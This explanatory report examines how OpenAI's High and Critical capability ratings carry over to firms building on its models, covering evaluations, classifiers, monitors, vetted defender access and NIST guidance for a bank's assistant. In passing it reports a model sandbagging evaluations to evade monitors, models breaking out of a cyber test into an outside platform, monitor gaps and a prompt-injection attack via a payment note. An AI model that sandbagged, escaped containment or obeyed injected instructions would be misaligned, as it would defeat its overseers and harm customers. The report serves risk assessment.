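# Whether frontier developers' capability thresholds transfer to downstream deployers

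## What a capability threshold measures, and who stands downstream

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several publish safety policies built around capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, described in advance, at which the developer says a model needs stronger safeguards, such as refusals, monitoring or restricted access. The developer tests each new model, decides whether it has reached a threshold (the model's rating), and chooses safeguards accordingly. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the research nonprofit METR, lists features that such policies share, including conditions for halting development and an intention to test models in ways that do not underestimate their abilities.

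Many people use these models through products from firms other than the developer. Those firms may have given the model a new interface, connected it to tools or trained it further. Whether the developer's rating still applies to such a product depends on what the developer measured.

### High and Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), now in its second version, covers three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI sets two thresholds in each. A model reaches High when its abilities significantly increase an existing route to severe harm. It reaches Critical when they open a new kind of route with no ready precedent. The self-improvement thresholds concern how much a model speeds up AI research, OpenAI's own above all, so the other two areas matter more to most outside firms. Slightly shortened, their thresholds are these:

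| Area | High | Critical |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biological and chemical | The model gives novices meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, in creating known biological or chemical threats | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, once connected to equipment, completes the whole engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or novel biological threat without a human |
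| Cybersecurity | The model makes cyber operations easier to scale, either because it can automate a whole attack on a reasonably hardened target or because it can automatically find and exploit vulnerabilities that are operationally relevant | With tools, the model finds and builds working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened critical systems without a human, or it devises and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone |

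A zero-day exploit is an attack on a software flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.

OpenAI's High threshold for biology concerns help to novices, defined as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. That would include a biology graduate but not an experienced virologist. If a model saved the virologist months of work on a known pathogen, this would not count toward High, or toward Critical, which requires the expert to be developing something new. Perhaps OpenAI left this case out because such an expert needs little help to begin with. But a firm that sells software to professional laboratories has customers like this virologist.

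Testers are looking for uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than with the tools they would otherwise have. The baseline is what the novice could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. If OpenAI compared each model only with the one before it, a series of small improvements could together enable a novice to make a weapon without any single improvement being large enough to count. But a downstream firm often wants to compare its product with whatever else its users can get today, and a High rating does not provide that comparison. OpenAI addresses a version of that question separately. If another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own safeguards, provided that it says so publicly, the change does not meaningfully add to overall risk, and its safeguards stay stronger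 than the other developer's.

The outcome this threshold describes is the creation of a *known* threat. The concern is that non-state groups could commit chemical or biological terrorism more often, using agents that already exist. New agents fall under the Critical threshold.

OpenAI also sets a severity floor, in a footnote. Harm counts as "severe" only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI set this floor high on purpose and says its other safety work covers lesser harms. A chatbot that gives one patient the wrong dose falls far below the floor, as does an agent that wipes a customer's database. For most firms, those are the harms that bring lawsuits, and neither threshold covers them.

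A model below High has no label in OpenAI's scheme, which is easy to misread as a rating of "low risk". OpenAI used to have "low" and "medium" labels, but it dropped both in version 2 because they played no part in how it ran the process. It has also dropped persuasion, whose risks it decided did not meet the definition of severe harm, and moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to a list of topics for further research.

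The cyber thresholds are defined differently. High describes only the work that the model automates, with no novice or baseline year for comparison, and phrases such as "reasonably hardened" leave much to judgment. An outside commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, credits version 2 with clearer thinking about how tests and safeguards fit together but expresses moderate worry about the thresholds, "especially for cyber". In the system card for GPT-5.6, the safety report that accompanied its release, OpenAI explained that two of the models could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits but could not carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks on hardened targets, which put them at High but below Critical. The first Critical condition also refers to a model *with tools*, so whether a model meets it depends partly on tools that someone else may supply.

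OpenAI is revising these definitions. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of an internal cybersecurity test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, OpenAI found early signs that another model, Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI cited both in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and promised to "evolve" the framework, and Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that the rewriting had begun. No third version appears to have come out by early December. OpenAI's September 1 assessment of Astra, in *Path to Astra* (2026), applied the two Critical conditions from version 2, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, still has separate sections for High and Critical evaluations.

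The old wording therefore still applies. In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, and it committed to halting further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. Astra reached Critical before the framework was updated. OpenAI did pause certain training for two weeks and held back some larger runs for longer. It then concluded that its new safeguards were sufficient and released the model in early September. It described those safeguards in blog posts and a system card rather than in the framework.

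### From threat model to safeguards

A capability threshold is based on a threat model, which describes who could cause which harm, by what steps, and with what help from the model. OpenAI tracks an area only if there is a plausible path to the harm, tests can measure the relevant ability, and the harm is severe, newly possible because of frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, reviews and approves the threat models. The threshold is the point on the path to harm where the model's help would start to matter.

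OpenAI's testers then try to get the model to do whatever the attacker in the threat model could get it to do, which is called elicitation. They use the highest settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, and the best available scaffolds (software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts). If OpenAI plans to release the model's weights, the testing should include fine-tuning (further training on new data), because outsiders will be able to do it too.

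Automated tests come first, each with a preset score indicating that the model may have crossed the threshold. More expensive work, such as expert attacks on the model, laboratory studies or outside evaluation, can follow. In biology, the tests cover five stages of making a weapon: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. They check, for example, whether the model can troubleshoot laboratory processes and order precursor materials online.

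The Safety Advisory Group decides the rating by judging all the evidence, including how sound the tests were, rather than relying on a single score. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark for turning known vulnerabilities into working exploits. Because those vulnerabilities might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. During that test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts also tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host machine, and it chained several flaws in the operating system to go from an ordinary account to full control.

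A rating can also begin as a precaution. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, OpenAI said only that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It tightened its monitoring before reaching a firm conclusion more than three weeks later. Similarly, in the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI "decided to treat" one model as High in biology. Anyone who relies on a rating should check whether it reflects a demonstrated ability or one that the testers could not rule out.

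Underestimates of capability are more troubling. OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use, since scaffolds and techniques keep improving. Models may also underperform on purpose (sandbagging). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could sandbag in evaluations without detection when testers pushed it to evade their monitors. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) raised the same worry about the next release, whose results on the High-level biology tests had slipped slightly, though he doubted that the models deserved a Critical rating in biology. The framework's remedy is to test in a way that overcomes sandbagging or, failing that, to assume a cautious upper bound.

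The last step is to assess the safeguards. For each deployment, OpenAI lists the ways severe harm could occur, pairs each with safeguards, and decides how to measure whether they work. Against a malicious user, it can argue that the model refuses and withstands jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals), that monitoring would catch the user in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. It has separate arguments for a model that causes harm on its own initiative. The Safety Advisory Group then considers whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of that deployment, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. OpenAI does not define "sufficiently" numerically. According to the same outside commentary, the framework contains nothing about the level of assurance required and so "isn't much of a commitment".

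### Ability before safeguards

OpenAI uses a model's rating to decide which safeguards it needs, so the rating has to come first and describe the model's ability without them. If OpenAI rated the protected version, good refusals would lower the rating, and the lower rating would remove the reason for having the refusals.

Astra's exploit benchmark figures reflect the access that OpenAI gives cyber defenders through its Daybreak Blue program, not the default product. In a different set of tests, Astra refused 91.5% of jailbreak requests for disallowed cyber help, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The exploit results count toward Astra's capability rating, which would still have been Critical if the model had refused every request. The refusal rate counts toward the case for release.

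A rating also doesn't measure the risk of a product. Suppose two firms build on the same High-rated model. One runs a help desk that answers questions about parcel deliveries and filters out everything else. The other sells an agent that can run code on its customers' networks. The model has the same rating in both products, but the risk depends on who can reach the dangerous ability, which tools come with it, what the filters stop and what an attacker could damage. A test of the model alone covers very little of that.

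Thresholds could also be based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Compute is easy to count, and lawmakers use it as a rough measure of capability, but it is a poor guide to any particular danger because two models with equal compute can differ greatly at virology. It has also become a worse guide to overall capability. In 2025 OpenAI observed that advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities without as much training as before. Its framework defines thresholds by what a model can do and specifies no amount of compute.

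A risk threshold, such as a cap on the yearly probability that a model contributes to a thousand deaths, would be closer to what people care about. But that probability is hard to estimate, while a developer can test for a capability before release. For a kind of attack that has never happened, someone would have to guess how many people would attempt it, how competent they are, and how often they would fail for reasons unrelated to AI.

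Developers still have to guess about attackers, both when they build the threat model and when they judge which safeguards are "sufficient". A downstream firm that sees only the word "High" learns the result of the capability measurement, but has to supply its own threat model and decide for itself which safeguards are sufficient.

### The supply chain

An AI research assistant for biology laboratories might involve several organizations. An AI company, the upstream developer, trains the underlying model. A cloud company runs the model on its servers. A small software firm connects it to scientific databases, writes instructions for it and sells the resulting assistant. A university buys the assistant, and its researchers ask it questions.

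OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a set of policy proposals on cybersecurity, names these roles. The cloud company is an inference provider, a service that hosts and runs models. Deployers are organizations that serve models or AI-based applications to end users, here the software firm and arguably the university. The researchers are the users. If the software firm trained the model further on laboratory records, it would become a modifier, a company that changes the model itself, and could still be a deployer. One company can also fill nearly every role, as OpenAI does when it trains, hosts and sells ChatGPT. With open weights, which anyone can download and run, the developer may have no further part in the chain.

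Each company in the chain controls different safeguards. Refusals come with the model, at least until somebody retrains it. Classifiers that screen requests run on servers, so they protect a product only if its traffic passes through them. Investigations after the fact depend on records. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's current safeguards, describes how the company looks for misuse by combining information across many accounts, which no single customer could do. The software firm knows that its customers are laboratories and which databases the assistant can search, and the university knows who is using the assistant. Even a safeguard that stays in place can behave differently downstream. When OpenAI's monitor pauses a suspicious Astra task in ChatGPT, the user may get a chance to review it, but OpenAI warned that the task just stops for a company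 connected through the programming interface.

The rating, the test behind it, and the duty to act on the result could all pass down such a chain, but one may pass without the others.

The developer's rating is informative to a deployer if it is still true of the deployer's finished product and still useful to the deployer. A "High" rating probably transfers better than the absence of one. A deployer that builds a narrow product around a dangerous model makes the dangerous ability harder to reach but doesn't remove it from the model, so the warning still holds. A deployer that adds tools, a better scaffold or further training may bring out abilities that the developer's testers never saw. Another firm has little reason to treat the developer's results as an upper bound if the developer itself treats them as a lower bound.

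The downstream firm might repeat the test on its own product, which would directly answer the objection about added tools. To do so, it would need a version of the model that does not refuse, which a customer of a hosted service does not normally have. It would also need specialists in biology or computer security and, for some questions, a laboratory. Many firms have none of these. A firm that could run the test would still have to decide whether the developer's threat model, in which a novice causes thousands of casualties, fits the people who use its product.

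The duty to act is the hardest of the three to trace. The Preparedness Framework sets out OpenAI's commitments about its own conduct. Its triggers for a new assessment are steps that OpenAI takes, such as releasing a frontier model, enabling fine-tuning or publishing weights. A customer who builds a more powerful agent on the same model makes no promise under the framework, so any duty on that customer has to come from a contract, a law or the customer's own policy. OpenAI's cybersecurity proposals call for governments to require developers, inference providers, deployers and users to secure the systems they control. For the laboratory assistant, that would make the software firm responsible for the databases it connected and the university responsible for the accounts it handed out. It would not settle which of them has to find out whether the assistant, with those databases attached, can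 help a novice get further than the model alone could.

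## A product built on a hosted model: OpenAI's High and Critical ratings

A company that wants one of OpenAI's leading models in its product has to rent access to it. The company's software sends each request through an application programming interface (API) to the servers that run the model, which return an answer. The company can write instructions for the model and connect it to tools, but it never gets a copy of the model. OpenAI's rating should apply better to this arrangement than to any other downstream one, because nobody has changed the model.

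### How the ratings rose

OpenAI first applied its High rating in biology. It later recalled that in June 2025 its models were approaching High and it set out stronger safeguards. That summer it began treating new models, including GPT-5, as High. In cybersecurity, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* describes the coding model GPT-5.2-Codex as "very capable" but still below High. OpenAI dates its first High-rated cyber model to February 2026. According to AI Productivity's *GPT-5.4 System Card*, OpenAI developed safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex that month and extended them in March to GPT-5.4 Thinking, its first general-purpose model with protections for that level of cyber ability.

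By July, deployers could no longer avoid the High rating by choosing a cheaper model from the newest family. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lists all three GPT-5.6 models as High in both areas, including Luna, the fastest and least expensive.

Astra, released on September 3, was the first model OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity, and it is rated High for biology. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna followed on September 22 with High ratings in both areas. On November 17, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. In the system card, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI rates both models Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology. It also rates GPT-6.2 Astra High for AI self-improvement.

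The change to Sol probably affects more companies than the change to Astra. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes GPT-6.2 Sol as "our go-to model for everyday work". A customer that upgraded from GPT-6 Sol moved from a model rated High to one rated Critical, even if its product only summarizes invoices.

### The tests behind the ratings

Besides the exploit benchmarks, OpenAI compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on several tests of cyber ability:

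| Test | Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SRE-Bench | Reverse-engineer 262 program files without the source code, with four attempts at each | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Sandbox Bench | Exploit flaws in software modeled on parts of OpenAI's internal systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench | Complete a long attack scenario at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

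Irregular, an outside security laboratory, tested Astra on FrontierCyber and CyScenarioBench. Astra's successes included finding previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest FrontierCyber challenges.

OpenAI's own experts got a different result in the browser and operating-system trials described earlier. They gave Astra source code, debuggers, web access and up to 64 subagents (AI agents working on parts of the task). They supervised but were not allowed to contribute ideas. According to Astra's system card, the model broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this build lacked some of the protections in the production version. Astra adapted its attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It completed the operating-system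 attack within 12 hours.

These trials come closest to the wording of the Critical threshold, and they required resources that few products give their users. That is little reassurance for a company that sells long-running coding agents, because its product provides source code, debuggers and hours of uninterrupted work.

Outside tests of GPT-6.2 Astra point the same way. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which had been through a security design review and had no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the model solved it in all 12 runs. The testers had disabled the model's cyber safeguards, according to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026). The result is therefore evidence of the model's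 ability, and an ordinary API customer should not expect to reproduce it.

The High rating for biology rests on weaker evidence. OpenAI thinks that hands-on laboratory skill is one of the main obstacles for a novice, so it gave Astra four tests of laboratory troubleshooting and compared the scores with marks based on how well experts do:

| Test | Mark | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
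| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra met three of the four marks once OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers. OpenAI suspects that two of those three tests have become too easy to be informative. It calls the High rating precautionary and says laboratory studies might change it. Astra fell short of every preliminary mark on four tests designed for the Critical threshold, all of which involve predicting how proteins and viruses behave.

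Refusals would also mislead a customer that repeated these tests through the API, because counting them as failures would put Astra well below the mark for tacit knowledge.

### What protects a request

The model's trained refusals are one layer of protection, and their strength varies widely between models with the same rating. Astra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna are all rated High for biology. When OpenAI tried to jailbreak them with requests for the most severe kind of biological help, Astra refused 98.2% of the requests, Sol 81.3% and Luna 73.0%. These figures exclude the other safeguards that run in production, so they don't measure how often an attacker would succeed. But a customer choosing between Astra and Luna can't tell from the High rating how well each model resists attack.

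A newer model version isn't always harder to jailbreak. OpenAI found that the GPT-6.2 models were less resistant to jailbreaks in some respects, and it adjusted their refusal boundaries for high-risk requests. Mowshowitz judged that the adjustment "partly mitigated" the problem.

OpenAI may also test a model at different settings from those a customer uses. According to its *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, OpenAI measures dangerous capabilities at a model's maximum reasoning effort but measures safe behavior at the lowest setting, because most use happens there. If a customer runs an agent at high effort, the capability rating therefore applies to that setting, but the safety scores come from the lowest one.

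Classifiers add another layer of protection. Some monitor patterns inside the model as it writes. If these patterns suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether to block it. Every conversation also goes through a fast classifier that detects biology and cybersecurity topics and passes anything relevant to a slower reasoning model, which compares the answer with OpenAI's list of threats and can block it. These filters stop some work that the model itself would have done, such as large-scale searches for vulnerabilities by users OpenAI has not vetted.

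The layers can fail separately. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, tested several configurations of GPT-6.2 Astra before release. With the biological classifiers turned off, an early variant rarely refused requests about evading biosecurity screening. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. Variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout. A customer testing the finished service would have seen only refusals and had no way to tell that nearly all of them depended on the classifiers.

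With Astra, OpenAI also introduced a monitor for misalignment, meaning actions by the model that its user did not ask for, such as deleting data or copying it elsewhere. The monitor reads the model's chain of thought (its written reasoning) and its actions. It runs alongside the agent instead of approving each step, so some harm can occur before it intervenes.

### What the customer operates and what it can see

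OpenAI runs nearly all of this, but a customer can weaken the misalignment monitor just by its choice of interface. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the monitor as covering all tool-using work in Astra's external deployment. The system card is more specific:

- In the Responses API, the monitor can normally follow a whole task and pause or end it.
- If a Responses API request uses neither persistent chain of thought nor WebSockets (a connection that stays open), the monitor still checks it and can send an alert. But it cannot link such requests into one task or stop the task automatically.
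- In the older Chat Completions API, the monitor does not run. OpenAI's reason is that the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time there.

An engineer might pick one of these for speed or compatibility with old code without thinking of it as a safety decision. The Next Web (2026) reported that customers can also buy Astra through Amazon's Bedrock service. OpenAI describes its misalignment monitor as covering Codex, ChatGPT and the Responses API, so a Bedrock customer should ask which checks apply to its traffic and who receives the alerts.

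The rest of the customer's part is mostly optional. An enterprise customer can set up webhooks, which automatically notify its own systems when the monitor flags something. Without them, its security team has to find out another way why an agent stopped. OpenAI warns that a task the monitor stops through the API cannot resume, so a company needs a way to recover if its agent is stopped halfway through moving a client's records.

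A customer that serves many people can also attach a safety identifier to each request, which lets OpenAI trace behavior to a particular end user. OpenAI can then act against that person without affecting the product's other users.

Without an identifier, OpenAI may have only the customer's account to act against. Its options include monitoring the account more closely, blocking requests more strictly, removing access to advanced biology or cyber capabilities, and suspending or banning the account. It also prompts some account holders to apply for vetted access. The thresholds for these steps vary by product and change over time, and OpenAI does not publish them. Its public description of Astra's safeguards summarizes an internal report and omits details that could help attackers. A customer can't tell from this description how close one of its users is to getting the whole product suspended.

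OpenAI does not show customers Astra's full chain of thought, although the API can return summaries. When AISI tested Astra on long simulated cyber tasks, up to 80% of those summaries were missing. AISI warned that if this also happened in ordinary use, it could undermine monitoring that relies on the summaries. A customer could still record what its agent does, which may be more useful. In one of OpenAI's tests, a monitor with access to both Astra's actions and its reasoning caught every attack on a planted target, while a monitor with access only to the reasoning missed many once Astra knew about it.

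Some business customers have Zero Data Retention agreements, under which OpenAI does not keep their requests or the model's answers. The misalignment monitor is subject to these agreements, so OpenAI can't always explain in detail why it stopped a conversation. The customer may then have the only full record of what happened, if it kept one.

### Defenders whom the safeguards block

OpenAI's default safeguards have to work for customers it knows very little about. They restrict large-scale vulnerability research and building exploit chains because an attacker would want to do both. A company that tests its clients' software for weaknesses would also want to do both. It has its clients' permission, but its requests don't prove that it does.

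Default access greatly limits what such a company can do with the model. OpenAI measured how often Astra completed defensive tasks under default access and through Daybreak Blue, the lower tier of its program for vetted defenders. Astra completed 2.4% of proof-of-concept exploit tasks by default and 92% through Blue. These exploits show whether a flaw is really dangerous. For red-teaming, or simulated attacks on a system with its owner's consent, Astra completed 7.4% of tasks by default and 76.9% through Blue. A security product built on default access would hardly work for these purposes, however capable the model is.

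Before Astra's release, OpenAI acknowledged that it expected the safeguards to create "more friction than we ultimately intend" and warned that they might also interrupt long-running tasks and work with no obvious connection to security. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across frontier models, not only OpenAI's.

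The company responds by vetting customers. Daybreak Blue removes the system-level cyber filters, though the model can still refuse some requests, as eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* notes about GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's access through Blue is also limited. It fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced cyber requests.

The higher tier, Daybreak Red, offers models that OpenAI has trained for security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* says GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses fewer of the riskier requests that have both defensive and offensive uses. OpenAI released its successor, GPT-6 Cyber, to selected Red customers on November 5. According to OpenAI figures reported in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), the model built working exploits for 948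 Linux vulnerabilities, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla classed as high severity.

OpenAI's *Daybreak Red* documentation page gives Red customers a model name ending in "latest", which points to GPT-5.6-Cyber by default. OpenAI rates that model High and GPT-6 Cyber Critical. If OpenAI makes GPT-6 Cyber the default, customers' unchanged code will start calling a model rated Critical, so they have a particular reason to watch the rating.

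OpenAI's vetting suits a company's own security team better than a vendor's product. Organizations apply for their teams, and individuals can verify their identity. Members of Blue must also turn on Advanced Account Security, or they get standard access. A vendor that passes these checks has shown that its own staff are trustworthy, but the product's users may be its clients' employees, whom OpenAI has never checked. Before building on Blue, the vendor needs to confirm with OpenAI whether its approval covers those users.

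Biology has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. In SecureBio's tests, Astra's safeguards allowed 95.3% of harmless biology requests, down from 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but refused more of the requests they should refuse. The ordinary filters also block some help with legitimate but risky laboratory work. Through Trusted Access for Biology Research, OpenAI relaxes these filters for eligible life-sciences organizations after checking the institution and its intended use, but it continues monitoring and still prohibits the most dangerous requests. For the laboratory assistant described earlier, OpenAI would have to decide whether to approve the software firm, the university or both.

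### Users whom OpenAI cannot see

Other products instead make a dangerous user harder to notice. In its threat model for cybersecurity, OpenAI assumes that an attacker may split a harmful project into steps that each look acceptable and spread them over several sessions, accounts or products. In biology, it expects a novice to need repeated, tailored help, so it worries more about persistent probing than about a single bad answer. In both cases, OpenAI has to connect requests from the same person.

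Suppose a tutoring company sends the questions of 50,000 students through one account without identifiers, and one student returns every evening with another step of a dangerous project. The classifiers still check each request and may catch one that is bad enough by itself, but the pattern over several weeks is much harder to find among the other students' chemistry questions. Many unrelated students asking about infectious diseases might also look like one persistent person.

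Identifiers would help only if they stayed attached to the same person. If OpenAI blocks a student who then gets a new identifier by opening another account with the tutoring company, the block achieves little. The tutoring company, rather than OpenAI, can require a payment card or school login and notice a returning user. OpenAI's safeguards for the product therefore depend partly on how the tutoring company handles sign-ups, which no test of the model measures.

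A company may have good reasons to tell OpenAI little about its users. A health service, for example, should not send patients' names to an AI supplier. It could send a random code for each patient and keep the list that links codes to names. OpenAI could then report that a worrying series of requests came from one code, and the service could investigate. The service would need someone to receive the report who has the authority to act on it. If the service has Zero Data Retention, it would also need its own logs.

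### A common scale for jailbreaks

When someone finds a new jailbreak, OpenAI and its customers both have to decide how serious it is. OpenAI's testers first measure how much prohibited behavior the jailbreak unlocks. If it unlocks any, they then measure how much of the model's ability is left, because a jailbroken model that can no longer do difficult work is less dangerous. For cybersecurity, they use ExploitBench, starting with a small part of it and then moving on to the full benchmark.

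Four private firms tested Astra this way before its release and found no jailbreak that met the criteria. In its own searches, OpenAI found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploit development, and it added mitigations. Its searchers had an advantage because they could read the model's chain of thought and the internal safeguard policies. Even the outside firms had more information than ordinary product access provides, because they could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked them.

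In September OpenAI was working with other companies on a common system for rating jailbreaks. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for frontier developers, proposed a severity scale. With a shared scale, a developer could attach a level to a warning, and a customer could decide ahead of time at which level to switch off a tool and at which to take the product offline. A customer that caught a user getting past the refusals could report the incident on the same scale, so that OpenAI's response team could compare it with other reports.

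The customer would still have to adjust the level for its own product, because the same jailbreak is more urgent in an agent with access to clients' networks than in a parcel help desk.

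## A narrow product assessed with NIST's profiles

Suppose a US bank builds a customer-service assistant on a hosted model rated High for cybersecurity. The assistant answers questions about fees, loans and accounts. Once a customer logs in, it can look up that customer's records and recent payments, freeze a card, refund a fee of up to $50, and change a mailing address. The bank doesn't train the model further, and its customers have no use for the model's hacking ability.

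The bank has to work out what could go wrong and whether the rating is relevant to any of those problems. Much of the US guidance on such questions comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. Its AI guidance is voluntary.

### The framework and its profiles

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) divides AI risk management into four functions. "Govern" covers an organization's policies and who is responsible for what. "Map" means working out what a system is for, whom it affects and how it could cause harm. "Measure" means testing for those harms, and "manage" means deciding what to do about them. Govern applies to everything an organization does with AI, while the other three can apply to one system at a time.

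Governing the assistant would include naming an executive with the authority to switch it off. To map it, the bank would list the records it can read and the three actions it can take. The bank would then measure how often the assistant makes mistakes, and might manage a bad result by removing its ability to change addresses.

The framework is meant for any sector and any use, so it is very general. A profile applies it to a particular setting. NIST published its Generative AI Profile, numbered AI 600-1, in July 2024. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024), a law firm's summary, the profile deals with risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. It lists 12:

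- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- confabulation, or confidently stated falsehoods
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- data privacy
- environmental impacts
- harmful bias and homogenization
- human-AI configuration, which includes people trusting a system too much
- information integrity
- information security
- intellectual property
- obscene, degrading or abusive content
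- value chain and component integration

Only the weapons and information security categories overlap much with OpenAI's thresholds. Information security includes attacks that a model helps someone carry out as well as attacks on the model itself.

The value chain category concerns components from other organizations, such as a pretrained model the buyer could not fully vet. NIST suggests writing security requirements into contracts, keeping a list of approved suppliers, monitoring pretrained models after adopting them, and planning for a supplier's failure. The bank might therefore ask for notice whenever its supplier changes the model or its rating. It would also need enough staff to take over if the supplier suspended its account.

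*NIST AI 600-1*, an online guide to the profile, says that the profile covers instructions injected by users or through outside content but does not extend to agents. The bank's assistant is a modest agent, since it can act as well as talk. On November 9, NIST (2026) began to fill this gap by releasing a draft classification of attacks on AI agents and ways to limit them. It is taking comments until December 18.

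The third document, NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), or Cyber AI Profile, follows the agency's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 instead of the four AI functions. Many security teams already use that framework. NIST calls the document a "community profile" and has made others for manufacturing, finance and telecommunications. American Banker's *Banks get new federal guidance on AI cyber risks* presented the draft to bankers as a complement to their existing risk frameworks.

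The Cyber AI Profile covers the security of AI systems, the use of AI for defense, and attacks that use AI. Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence for Public Comment* reports that customer service is one of NIST's examples of the first area, so the assistant falls under it. But the High rating is more relevant to attacks that use AI, because if models with that ability are on sale, criminals may use one against the bank whether or not the bank buys one.

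This guidance could still change. NIST is revising the main framework, partly because a 2025 White House plan directed it to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. The Generative AI Profile is final. It was unchanged in early 2026, and no replacement appears to have come out since. The Cyber AI Profile is still a preliminary draft from December 2025. NIST planned a fuller public draft for 2026, but in mid-November the profile's page still listed its status as "Reviewing Comments".

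The "SI" stands for "super intelligence". NIST is adopting the term under an executive order of September 29, 2026, according to its *Super intelligence* page. The term covers what agencies used to call AI, so a bank shouldn't assume that a federal document using it concerns only unusually powerful systems.

### What the bank has to measure

| Risk | Example | Does the High rating help? | What the bank has to measure |
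| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong advice | The assistant tells a customer that repaying a loan early is free when it costs $400 | No | The rate of serious errors on real customers' questions |
| Leaked data | One customer sees another's balance | No | Whether test users can obtain records that are not theirs |
| Injected instructions | The assistant obeys text that an attacker hid in a payment note | Very little | How often planted instructions change what the assistant does |
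| Unauthorized actions | The assistant refunds $500 | Somewhat, if it can reach software with security flaws | Whether the bank's systems reject actions outside the limits |

Wrong advice is probably the most common of these problems. A model that can break into a browser may still get the early repayment fee wrong, because the correct answer is in the bank's own documents and may have changed recently. The bank can collect a random sample of real questions, have its staff write correct answers, and count the model's serious errors.

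The sample has to be large. If the assistant answers 300 questions without a serious error, the bank can be 95% confident only that the true error rate is below about 1 in 100. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the bank needs about 3,000 answers without a serious error. If the bank answers 20,000 questions a day, even a rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean 20 seriously wrong answers daily.

Leaks depend more on how the bank builds the assistant than on which model it uses. If the bank's database returns only the records of the customer who has logged in, the assistant can't reveal anyone else's, whatever a user persuades it to try. If the assistant can search every record and the bank relies on written instructions to stop it from revealing other customers' data, a user may get around them. In either case, staff can log in as one test customer and try to get another's data. The bank also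 has to check what it sends to the model's supplier and how long the supplier keeps it, because testing in the chat window wouldn't reveal either.

An attacker can inject instructions through the note on a payment. For example, they might send a customer one cent with a note telling the assistant to change the customer's mailing address. When the customer later asks about recent payments, the assistant reads the note. If it follows the instruction, the customer's next bank card goes to the attacker. The bank can plant similar notes in test accounts and count how often the assistant acts on them.

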